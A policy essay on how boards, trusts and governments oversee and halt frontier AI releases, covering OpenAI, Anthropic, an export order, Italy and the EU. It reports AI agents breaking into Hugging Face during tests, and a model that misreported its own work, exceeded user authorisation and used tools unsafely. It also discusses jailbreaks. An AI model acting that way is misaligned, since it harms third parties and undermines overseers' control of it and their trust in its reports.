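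The trial didn't settle whether Altman had misled his board. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. But the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so it didn't need to decide that question.

On this evidence, releases were part of the reason the directors stopped trusting Altman, but no known testimony describes them ordering him to hold back a model and being ignored. They had hardly any chance to give such an order, because they heard about ChatGPT after its launch and about the Indian test after Microsoft had begun it.

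### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created a safety committee of directors in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and it became an independent oversight body. The Decoder lists its four members as Zico Kolter, the chair and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI (2025), a summary of the company's voluntary commitments, an internal Safety Advisory Group first makes recommendations to managers, and the committee can then delay a major release until its concerns are resolved.

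The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have opposed the change, so they could ask for concessions. Fortune (2025) reports that Kolter's oversight was a key part of OpenAI's agreements with both states.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the fullest public terms. The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. A committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly get, plus any extra safety information they receive. A contract between the nonprofit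 and the company is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety matters. On those matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Outsiders have some oversight of these arrangements. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a court in San Francisco can hear disputes about the agreement. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These requirements would make it difficult to strip the committee of its powers quickly, though notice alone doesn't give the attorneys general a veto.

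The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter. In November 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release. At the trial six months later he testified that it had formally requested a delay twice. It had also delayed models "many other times" by asking for more information before its final review, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

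The requests for information may matter more than the formal delays. They suggest that releases are held for the committee, so directors who need more information can delay a model, which their predecessors could not do with ChatGPT. But Kolter gave no details of the models or how long the delays were. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they didn't much mind.

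The committee's weak point is still its access to information. Lopatto and Field report Kolter's estimate that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, but those people work for the managers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to add a second such director. Altman sits on both boards, so he helps choose the people who oversee him.

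The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much a committee might miss. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's account, staff connected suspicious activity by the company's AI agents to a test on 27 June and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. If the managers themselves hadn't understood them, the board papers wouldn't have described the danger, so a right to see those papers wouldn't have helped.

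### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's arrangement relies mainly on the power to appoint directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which a trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose some of the directors, and eventually most of them. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic says it created the trust because becoming a public benefit corporation did not make its directors directly accountable to the public.

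The trust used this power in May 2025, when it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to Anthropic's board, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called him an ideal addition, so his appointment does not show that the trust could appoint somebody the founders opposed.

Anthropic's 2026 listing documents describe a split in control between a trust and the company's seven co-founders. The trust's five trustees hold a single Class T share, which elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board. The co-founders, acting by majority vote, control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* explains. Dario Amodei therefore can't direct those votes by himself. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds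 that the trust can't dismiss him directly and would have to elect directors willing to do it.

The trust's majority may also be less secure than it sounds. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors by itself and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates a seventh, whom nobody can appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* confirms that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. If HeadTopics describes the seventh seat correctly, the trust can choose only three of the seven directors by itself, and needs a fourth who is acceptable to the founders for a majority.

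| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members? | The nonprofit's board, which includes Altman | The existing trustees |
| Who can remove or weaken it? | The nonprofit's board, after warning California of any material change to its authority | Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders |
| Who chooses the company's directors? | The nonprofit's board | The trust chooses most of them, with limits on the seventh seat; shareholders choose the rest |
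| What must it be told? | Everything the company's directors regularly receive, and extra safety information they are given | Under the 2023 design, advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company |
| Can it halt a release? | Yes | Not directly |

Shareholders would probably find it hard to remove the trust without the founders, who hold just over half of the general votes. This protects the trust from investors who want faster releases, but does less to protect the public if the founders and investors make the same mistake.

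Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decided whether to deploy a model with new dangerous capabilities. They had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the trust before going ahead. Trustees who disagreed could complain or begin replacing directors, but the model would probably have been out before a new board met. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee is better placed than the trust to act in time, but it has no publicly known power to halt a release on its own.

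Neither the trust nor the committee is known to have had a serious fight with its managers. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, whom HeadTopics quotes on Anthropic, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. OpenAI gave up a planned release in September 2026 that might have been such a test.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing long tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, and sometimes tried to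 use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a detailed Greek summary of the interview, attributes the decision to "the company". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) likewise quotes Jain and mentions no committee or board. OpenAI has not publicly said whether Kolter's committee took part.

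There are at least three possibilities. The managers may have decided by themselves after seeing the test results. The committee may have asked for a delay, and the managers may then have given up on the model instead of fixing it. Or the managers may have expected the committee to object and never submitted the model. In the last case, the committee would have influenced the decision without doing anything, and outsiders couldn't tell that the managers hadn't acted alone.

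The public statements suggest that managers made the decision, since a manager announced and explained it. If so, the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's managers can restrain themselves, but it doesn't show whether a board could restrain them. The decision had a downside for the managers, because they announced it the day before the company's annual developer conference. But a model that misreports its own work would also annoy paying customers, and OpenAI had other products to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two models to the GPT-6 line the week before and expected to release more soon. A board is needed most when a dangerous model would sell well and the company has nothing to replace it.

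### What would show that a veto works

The clearest evidence that a board can overrule its managers would be a case in which the managers recommended a release in writing, the directors refused, the model stayed unreleased and the directors kept their seats. One of Kolter's two formal delays at OpenAI may already be such a case. Without giving technical details that would help an attacker, OpenAI could publish when each model reached the committee, what the managers had recommended, how long the delay lasted and what changed before the release. The annual public reports it promised California would be an obvious place to publish these facts.

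The number of models reviewed also matters. Two delays in five reviews would suggest an active committee, while two in 50 might mean it approves nearly everything, or that managers have learned not to send it bad models. Records of models that managers changed or withdrew shortly before a review would help distinguish between these explanations.

Outsiders also need to know how quickly bad news reaches the directors. OpenAI could say when the committee first heard about the warnings of 27 June and 4 July. An auditor could also choose a dozen safety incidents from the company's internal logs and check when, if ever, the directors learned of each. An auditor could do the same at Anthropic and also check whether the trustees had heard. The directors should have a few technical staff who report to them, and managers shouldn't control those employees' pay or promotion. Then the directors' next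 warning wouldn't depend on an employee meeting one of them in a corridor.

It is harder to test whether a veto would survive another staff revolt. The 2025 agreements formally protect the committee's powers, but they can't stop employees from resigning or a rival from hiring them. Directors can prepare by telling staff what would make them block a model and by having evidence ready if they block one. They are also more likely to keep their seats if they stop one release than if they dismiss a popular chief executive, because few engineers would resign over a six-week delay.

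## Whether a defective procedure justifies resistance

Labour arbitrators' standard answer to workers who think an order breaks the rules is "obey now, grieve later". A worker who thinks her boss has no right to move her to another department is expected to go anyway and file a grievance, a formal complaint under the union's contract. An arbitrator then decides who was right. If she refuses to go, the employer can usually discipline her even if the order did break the contract.

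Harry Shulman, who settled disputes between Ford and its workers' union, gave the classic explanation in his *Ford Motor Co.* decision of 1944. A factory "is not a debating society", he wrote, and production has to continue while the two sides argue. He added that a breach may seem obvious to one side but not to the other, and that neither side can be the final judge.

Arbitrators generally make exceptions for orders that would put the worker in unusual danger or make her break the law, since a later ruling cannot undo an injury. The danger exception is narrow. In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), miners had refused to work under foremen who had falsified safety records. The US Supreme Court held that an honest belief in danger did not protect the strikers without "ascertainable, objective evidence" to support it.

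The rule suits most orders to hold back a model. Suspending a release loses the developer money but rarely endangers anyone or breaks a law, and the developer can complain about the procedure during the suspension. The comparison is weaker on compensation. A worker who wins her grievance normally gets any pay she lost. The main statute for suing American federal agencies doesn't allow damages, so a developer that wins can resume the release but can't recover its lost sales.

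### How likely the danger must be

Overseers often have to decide before they know whether a danger is real. An order that suspends a release while the overseer is still examining the facts is an *interim stop*. Courts do something similar when they grant a preliminary injunction, which holds one side back until the trial. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute over the distribution of surgical staplers, Judge Richard Posner proposed a formula for such cases. An overseer can adapt it and suspend a model if

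p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm the stop would prevent during the review, and C is the loss from suspending a model that turns out to be safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 500 and C is 20. The two sides are then equal when p is 20/520, or about 3.8%. If the chance of danger is 10%, suspending the model prevents an expected harm of 50 and causes an expected loss of 18, so the overseer should suspend it. If the chance is 2%, the expected harm is 10 and the expected loss is 19.6, so the overseer should not. With these values, even a developer that is 95% sure its model is safe should accept the stop, because the remaining 5% chance of danger is above the 3.8% threshold.

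The threshold is much lower for releases that nobody can undo. A developer can switch off a hosted model when the review ends, so H covers only the harm done in those few weeks. If it publishes the weights, H includes the harm that the copies do for years. If that raises H to 5,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and a 2% chance of danger is enough to justify a stop. Once the weights are out, though, a stop prevents very little and H is close to zero.

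Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, disliked reducing such decisions to a formula. Nobody can measure H or C for a new model with much confidence. If C were 200 instead of 20, the threshold would rise to about 29%, and a 10% chance of danger would no longer be enough. C could well be large for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

The formula also shows why an interim stop needs a review and an end date. C grows every week, while p should change as testers learn more. If a week of tests brings p down from 10% to 2%, the overseer should lift the stop. If the overseer runs no tests, it will never have a reason to lift the stop, which can then become a permanent ban even though no one has shown that the model is dangerous.

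### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department stopped Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department doesn't have to consult the public before sending one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

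Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes from a copy. Anthropic had to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it didn't. The restrictions would last "until further notice". Lutnick cited laws and explained how to apply for a licence, but not why the restrictions were necessary.

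He relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers disagree about whether either covers what the department did.

They disagree mainly over whether a foreigner who types a question into Fable receives an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

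Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the wording of the regulations. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology, and Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights or code. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it millions of questions and training their own model on the answers. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code, with a lot of work, from the version that computers run, and giving that version to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export under the regulations.

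Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority "plausible". The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If hacking tools are controlled items, an answer that helps someone build one might count as technology. This theory would support restrictions on dangerous answers. It is harder to argue that it justifies a ban on every answer, including harmless ones, unless the department can show that Anthropic's filters don't work. The letter also restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled item that they would help to make.

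The provision on military intelligence has a different problem. It concerns only particular countries, but the letter also covered Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, and the department might say that a Dane could pass answers on to Russia. R Street notes that an American could do the same, and the letter didn't prevent that.

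Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026)). They asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked who had tested the model, whether rival models had the same abilities, when officials had first told Anthropic of their concerns, and what would get the order lifted. A well-made order would have included most of this information.

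Judging by the public arguments, the department seems to have had a fairly strong claim to control the weights but a weak one to control ordinary use over the internet. The order was therefore probably valid for foreign employees who could access the weights, but its validity was doubtful for nearly everyone else it affected.

The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, nevertheless finds the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous skills, the cautious course is to stop access first and "adjudicate the technical merits later". This is the overseer's version of "obey now, grieve later", and the interim-stop formula often supports it. But no one was due to adjudicate the merits. Anthropic could only negotiate or apply for a licence from the department that had just stopped it.

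### The customer that sued

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's product depended on Anthropic's models and that some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It wanted the court to cancel the order and planned to ask for a preliminary injunction.

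TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes the complaint's claim that Anthropic had cut Legion off only "under threat of enforcement consequences". Without that claim, the government might have argued that Legion's dispute was with Anthropic, which had switched the models off for everyone although the letter mentioned only foreigners. Legion also claimed that the models were "informational materials", which American sanctions law exempts from certain controls to protect the exchange of ideas across borders.

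The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Legion dropped its claims days later (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. American courts sometimes rule on an order that has already ended, if such orders are too brief to litigate and likely to recur, but Legion didn't ask for such a ruling.

HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may work better than litigation. Anthropic cooperated and had Fable back in 19 days. A court might have been nearly as fast, since Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 23 days after the formal designation, but it might also have refused, as the judges in Washington did the following month. Anthropic would have had a harder case against the Commerce Department, because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the statute that courts normally use to review federal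 agencies. Anthropic would have had to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Negotiation was a sensible choice for Anthropic, but it didn't settle the legal arguments about the department's letter, and the department can still send the same kind of letter to another developer.

### The June order and the request to OpenAI

President Trump had signed his executive order on voluntary review ten days before the Fable letter. R Street reports that he had scrapped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders objected. It argues that the letter amounted to exactly the mandatory preclearance that the order disclaimed.

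This is a good political criticism but a weak legal one. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but that clause covers only that section. Later clauses leave agencies' existing legal powers intact and deny everyone any right to enforce the order in court. Anthropic therefore couldn't have relied on the order against Lutnick.

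The last of those clauses also affects developers that do take part. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the scheme covers, and the order gives developers no way to appeal. Officials and developers choose together which "trusted partners" get a model early. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reported in August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the finished framework. The companies best placed to negotiate with the government could therefore read the rules before their smaller competitors.

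OpenAI received its request before these rules existed. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that in late June Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of partners, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. OpenAI publicly described the arrangement as a "short-term step" towards wider release, and De Mooy says it lasted two weeks.

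Two weeks is a modest delay, and a staged release is a reasonable precaution for a model with strong hacking skills. But the procedure was poor, and in one respect worse than the one Anthropic faced. OpenAI received a request rather than a signed letter like Anthropic's, which a judge could read. Because OpenAI was legally free to refuse, there was no decision for a court to cancel. Yet the government had shut down a competitor's models less than two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could reasonably wonder what would happen if it said no.

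A developer that turns down such a request still has to decide whether the danger is likely enough to justify waiting, because the lack of a legal order doesn't make the model safer. If the developer thinks the request is groundless, it could ask officials to put their concern in writing. They would then have to give a reason, issue a proper order or drop the matter.

### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted just as suddenly but gave reasons. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority's president signed the order alone under an urgency rule, and his colleagues confirmed it afterwards. He listed the suspected violations: OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, sometimes produced false information about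 people, and didn't check users' ages. He also mentioned a recent data leak. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and 30 to go to court.

OpenAI said it believed it complied with privacy law, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy anyway. On 11 April the Garante published a list of changes that would get the order lifted, including a clear notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI made enough of them to bring ChatGPT back on 28 April, after about four weeks.

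Critics thought a nationwide block was too harsh for violations that weren't going to injure anyone that April. In the formula, H was fairly small, so the Garante needed a high p. It may have had one, because several of the alleged failings were easy to check, such as whether ChatGPT asked for a user's age.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company called disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. OpenAI had complied in 2023 and changed its product, and it still won in court. But the ruling came almost three years after the block and concerned only the fine, so it did not help the Italians who had lost ChatGPT for a month.

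### Rights under the EU AI Act

The European Commission would have to follow a fuller procedure before it restricted or withdrew a model under the AI Act. Article 94 gives providers of general-purpose models the protections in a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for its decision and explain how to appeal. It must normally hear the provider first, allowing at least ten working days. In an emergency it can act at once, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review its action. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also entitles the provider to see its file, except for confidential material.

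A provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Suing doesn't suspend the decision, although the court's president can suspend it if the case looks arguable and the matter is urgent. EU judges rarely treat financial loss as urgent unless it threatens the company's survival, so a large developer would probably have to keep its model off the market until the judgment, which can easily take more than a year. The Act sets no maximum length for a restriction. The Commission hasn't yet restricted a model, so nobody knows how well these rights work in practice.

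| | Fable 5 letter | GPT-5.6 request | Italy's 2023 order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Legal provisions but no facts | General security concerns | Published list of suspected violations | Exact grounds |
| Evidence | Described in calls | None made public | Mostly things anyone could check | Access to the file |
| Time limit | None | None published | None, but conditions for lifting within two weeks | None |
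| Appeal | Courts, on narrow grounds | No formal decision to appeal | Italian courts, within 30 days | General Court, within two months |
| Who decides | A cabinet member | White House offices | An independent authority | The Commission |

The Fable letter did badly on nearly every row, yet Anthropic got its model back sooner than OpenAI did in Italy. A poor procedure can still be quick, but its outcome depends on bargaining, which a company worth $900 billion can do much better than a small one.

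### What each defect justifies

Any defect in the procedure justifies an objection, even a failure to give reasons or an unfair deadline, and the objection may help the next company. Anthropic was right to publish its objections in June.

A court challenge makes sense when a judge could correct the defect. Judges can decide whether a statute covers remote access, order officials to give reasons, or examine secret evidence in private. They can also ask why an official stopped one company's model and left a similar one on sale. A court is also a sensible place to contest an order issued out of spite, because the model may be dangerous even if the official was vindictive.

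Refusing to comply is much harder to defend, because a flaw in the procedure is weak evidence of whether the model is safe. If officials forget to give reasons, the probability of harm, p, might still be 10%. A developer that keeps selling the model because the letter was badly drafted exposes strangers to that risk in order to punish officials for their mistake.

There are a few exceptions. A developer may ignore an order from an overseer that has no power at all over the subject, as Anthropic could if the Postal Service ordered it to withdraw a model. But specialists have to agree that the overseer lacks the power, and they disagreed about Fable. The labour arbitrators' exceptions also apply. A developer may refuse an order that would make it commit a crime, and it may delay a shutdown that would itself hurt people, for example by giving a hospital a few hours to switch systems. As with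 the miners, it would need evidence of the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Fable and Mythos while it was testing them, which harmed safety but was not the kind of immediate danger that would have excused keeping the models on sale.

The remaining exception covers a developer that can get a court hearing only by disobeying. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the US Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to undo work on their building plot or risk fines of up to $75,000 a day. The agency argued that they couldn't sue until it took them to court. The Supreme Court unanimously let them sue at once. Without such a ruling, people in their position must either obey an order they think unlawful or let the fines accumulate.

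A developer in that position should break the order as little as possible. Anthropic could have kept both models off the market but let one Canadian engineer go on using Fable. It could then have told the department and defended itself in the penalty case. This would have put almost nobody at risk, though the engineer and the legal department would have needed courage, since export violations can lead to prison. Legion's lawsuit suggests that no such test case was necessary in June.

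If developers always comply, officials may never improve their procedures. R Street warns that the Fable letter is now a "standing policy tool" for any future administration. The worry is serious because neither the Fable order nor the GPT-5.6 request led to a ruling. It is a reason for developers to sue more often, even after a settlement is in sight. Large developers can afford to, and they can sue without keeping a suspended model on sale.

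### What would remove the excuse

Current American plans mostly add duties for companies. On 3 December, officials and the six signatories of the White House accord agreed on dates for hiring outside auditors and holding board reviews, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those steps may be useful, but they don't limit how the government can stop a release.

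Congress would first have to settle who has the power. A statute could set out whether an overseer may restrict remote access to a model, and for which dangers. De Mooy suggests publishing the abilities that trigger a review while keeping the tests themselves secret, much as export rules long specified what strength of encryption needed a licence. The body that assesses the danger should also be separate from the one that gives the order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI make a written finding before its export officials can act.

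The Atlantic Council would also require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which is too strict for an interim stop. With the illustrative figures, a 10% chance of serious harm is enough to justify one, and an overseer that has to wait until the harm is under way has missed its best chance to prevent it. It would be better to require officials, within a day or two, to give the developer (or a judge, if the evidence is secret) a written estimate of the danger and the evidence for it.

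The Atlantic Council wants emergency orders to lapse after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence, and De Mooy wants reviews to end in release by default unless officials invoke a legal power. A developer could exploit either rule by answering questions slowly, so the time limit should pause while the developer withholds anything the testers need. Open-weight models need an exception because nobody can reverse their release. If the deadline passes, a judge should still have to approve the release.

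Appeals matter most. A judge or an independent panel with technical staff should hear the developer within about a week and be able to narrow or lift the order. In June, such a panel could have asked whether blocking Amazon's technique alone would have been enough. Governments might also compensate developers for stops that turn out to be groundless, as employers compensate workers who obeyed an order and then successfully challenged it. Officials would then have to take C seriously, but compensation should probably be capped because the prospect of a large bill could make them too timid. A developer that still refused under this procedure could only object that the overseer was wrong about the model, and it could make that objection to the panel without putting the model back on sale.

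## Tests for telling justified objection from self-serving resistance

Until somebody sets up such a panel, judges, directors, officials and reporters have to decide for themselves whether a developer's resistance is justified. The developer's motive, where people tend to start, doesn't show whether its objection is correct. The oil companies that challenged the American biofuel quota wanted to save money, but they were right that officials had tilted the projection. OpenAI's staff presumably meant no harm in June 2026 when they advised that nobody needed to stop some suspicious activity by the company's agents, but they were badly mistaken, and in July the agents broke into Hugging Face.

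A developer's selfish motive is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't show whether they are true. Nine questions are more useful. Eight are about how the developer resists, what it claims and who would suffer if it were wrong, and the ninth is about its earlier promises.

### Questions about accountability

Resistance should be open, because an overseer can only question conduct it knows about. An evaluator can check this by comparing what the developer tells the overseer with what it tells investors, the public and other officials, and by finding out what its trade associations are asking for. A dishonest firm could publish a candid letter of objection and let a trade group ask for the exemption it really wants. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) noted that many companies that supported AI regulation in public were much less supportive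 in private.

The developer should also comply while it argues, because other people bear the risk if the developer is wrong. The labour arbitrators' exceptions apply here too, and a customer's demands are not orders. Compliance is easy to check when an order has a date and time, as the Fable 5 order did, but it is also easy to fake. A developer could withdraw the named model and release a nearly identical one under another name, or restrict only the feature that reporters have noticed. When X first restricted Grok's images in January 2026, everyone could still make them with the edit button.

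One test is whether, a year after the dispute, the overseer still has its legal powers, enough staff and money, and access to the information it needs. A developer that has taken these away has also made the overseer less able to challenge it in later disputes. Winning in court doesn't fail this test, because a department loses nothing when a judge rules that it never had a power. A firm can appear to pass by leaving the overseer's powers alone while hiring away its best people. One expert told Wei and colleagues that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry.

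### Questions about expertise

A useful technical claim is specific enough to be proven wrong. "A cheaper model can find the same flaws" can be tested, while "this order will stop innovation" is too vague. An overseer can ask the developer which result would change its mind, and should be suspicious if the developer can't name one. A specific claim can still address an easier question than the one that matters. For example, Anthropic's June tests covered only Amazon's easy examples, though this may not have been intentional.

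Outsiders should be able to repeat the developer's tests, confidentially if publication would help attackers. A firm could cheat by choosing friendly testers, or by giving testers a version of the model with better safeguards than customers get, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road.

Businesses often give officials fewer sources to check than other commenters do. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on AI sent to US agencies by companies, universities and others. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. This is some evidence against the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material, at least in public comments.

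When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations. The number of citations is also a poor measure of quality, because one test that anybody can repeat may be better evidence than 50 references.

A good way to expose special pleading is to ask whether a developer would make the same objection on a competitor's behalf. An official could ask Anthropic whether the government should leave a competitor's model on sale after the same kind of jailbreak. Anthropic warned that the June standard would halt every developer's releases, so it would presumably have to say yes. A firm can fake impartiality by proposing a standard that it already meets and its rivals don't, so officials should also ask who wrote the standard.

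### Questions about institutions

A developer that had a fair channel for contesting the decision should have used it. A channel is fair if someone other than the official who made the decision hears the developer's case soon enough for the ruling to matter. If no such channel existed, the developer has a good excuse for campaigning in public, though not for keeping a possibly dangerous model on sale. Firms can abuse a fair channel by suing only to delay, but delay helps them much less if the model stays off the market until the ruling.

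It also matters who would be harmed if the developer is wrong. If only its shareholders, or customers who understood the risk, would be harmed, outsiders can accept fairly weak evidence for its objection. They should demand much stronger evidence if an attacker could steal a stranger's medical records, especially as nobody can undo that harm. Developers sometimes describe their own losses as the public's. Delaying a release can hurt the public, but a developer that claims this should be able to say whom it hurts and estimate how many people that is.

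### Does the firm keep its own promises?

Developers often answer calls for outside rules by pointing to their own safety policies, so overseers need to know whether a firm would keep following its policy if doing so became expensive. Anthropic has withdrawn one important promise, and OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required at each. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy.

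Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place by itself. A RAND report had described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

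Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow the industry-wide list only where it can be confident that its rivals are following it too.

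Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Commenters in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disagreed about whether the old policy had ever required Anthropic to pause even if other developers didn't. The critics seem to be right that it had. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause, and Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of the policy that the old commitments applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

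Anthropic had always said that it might revise the policy, and by its own account it did so before its models reached the highest levels. Withdrawing the promise before it had to be kept was better than breaking it at the last moment, but an overseer would still be unwise to rely on Anthropic's next one.

Anthropic could still restrain itself without the pledge, as it showed in November when it paused releases and delayed training. But it announced a delay of at least six weeks, whereas the old policy might have required an open-ended pause.

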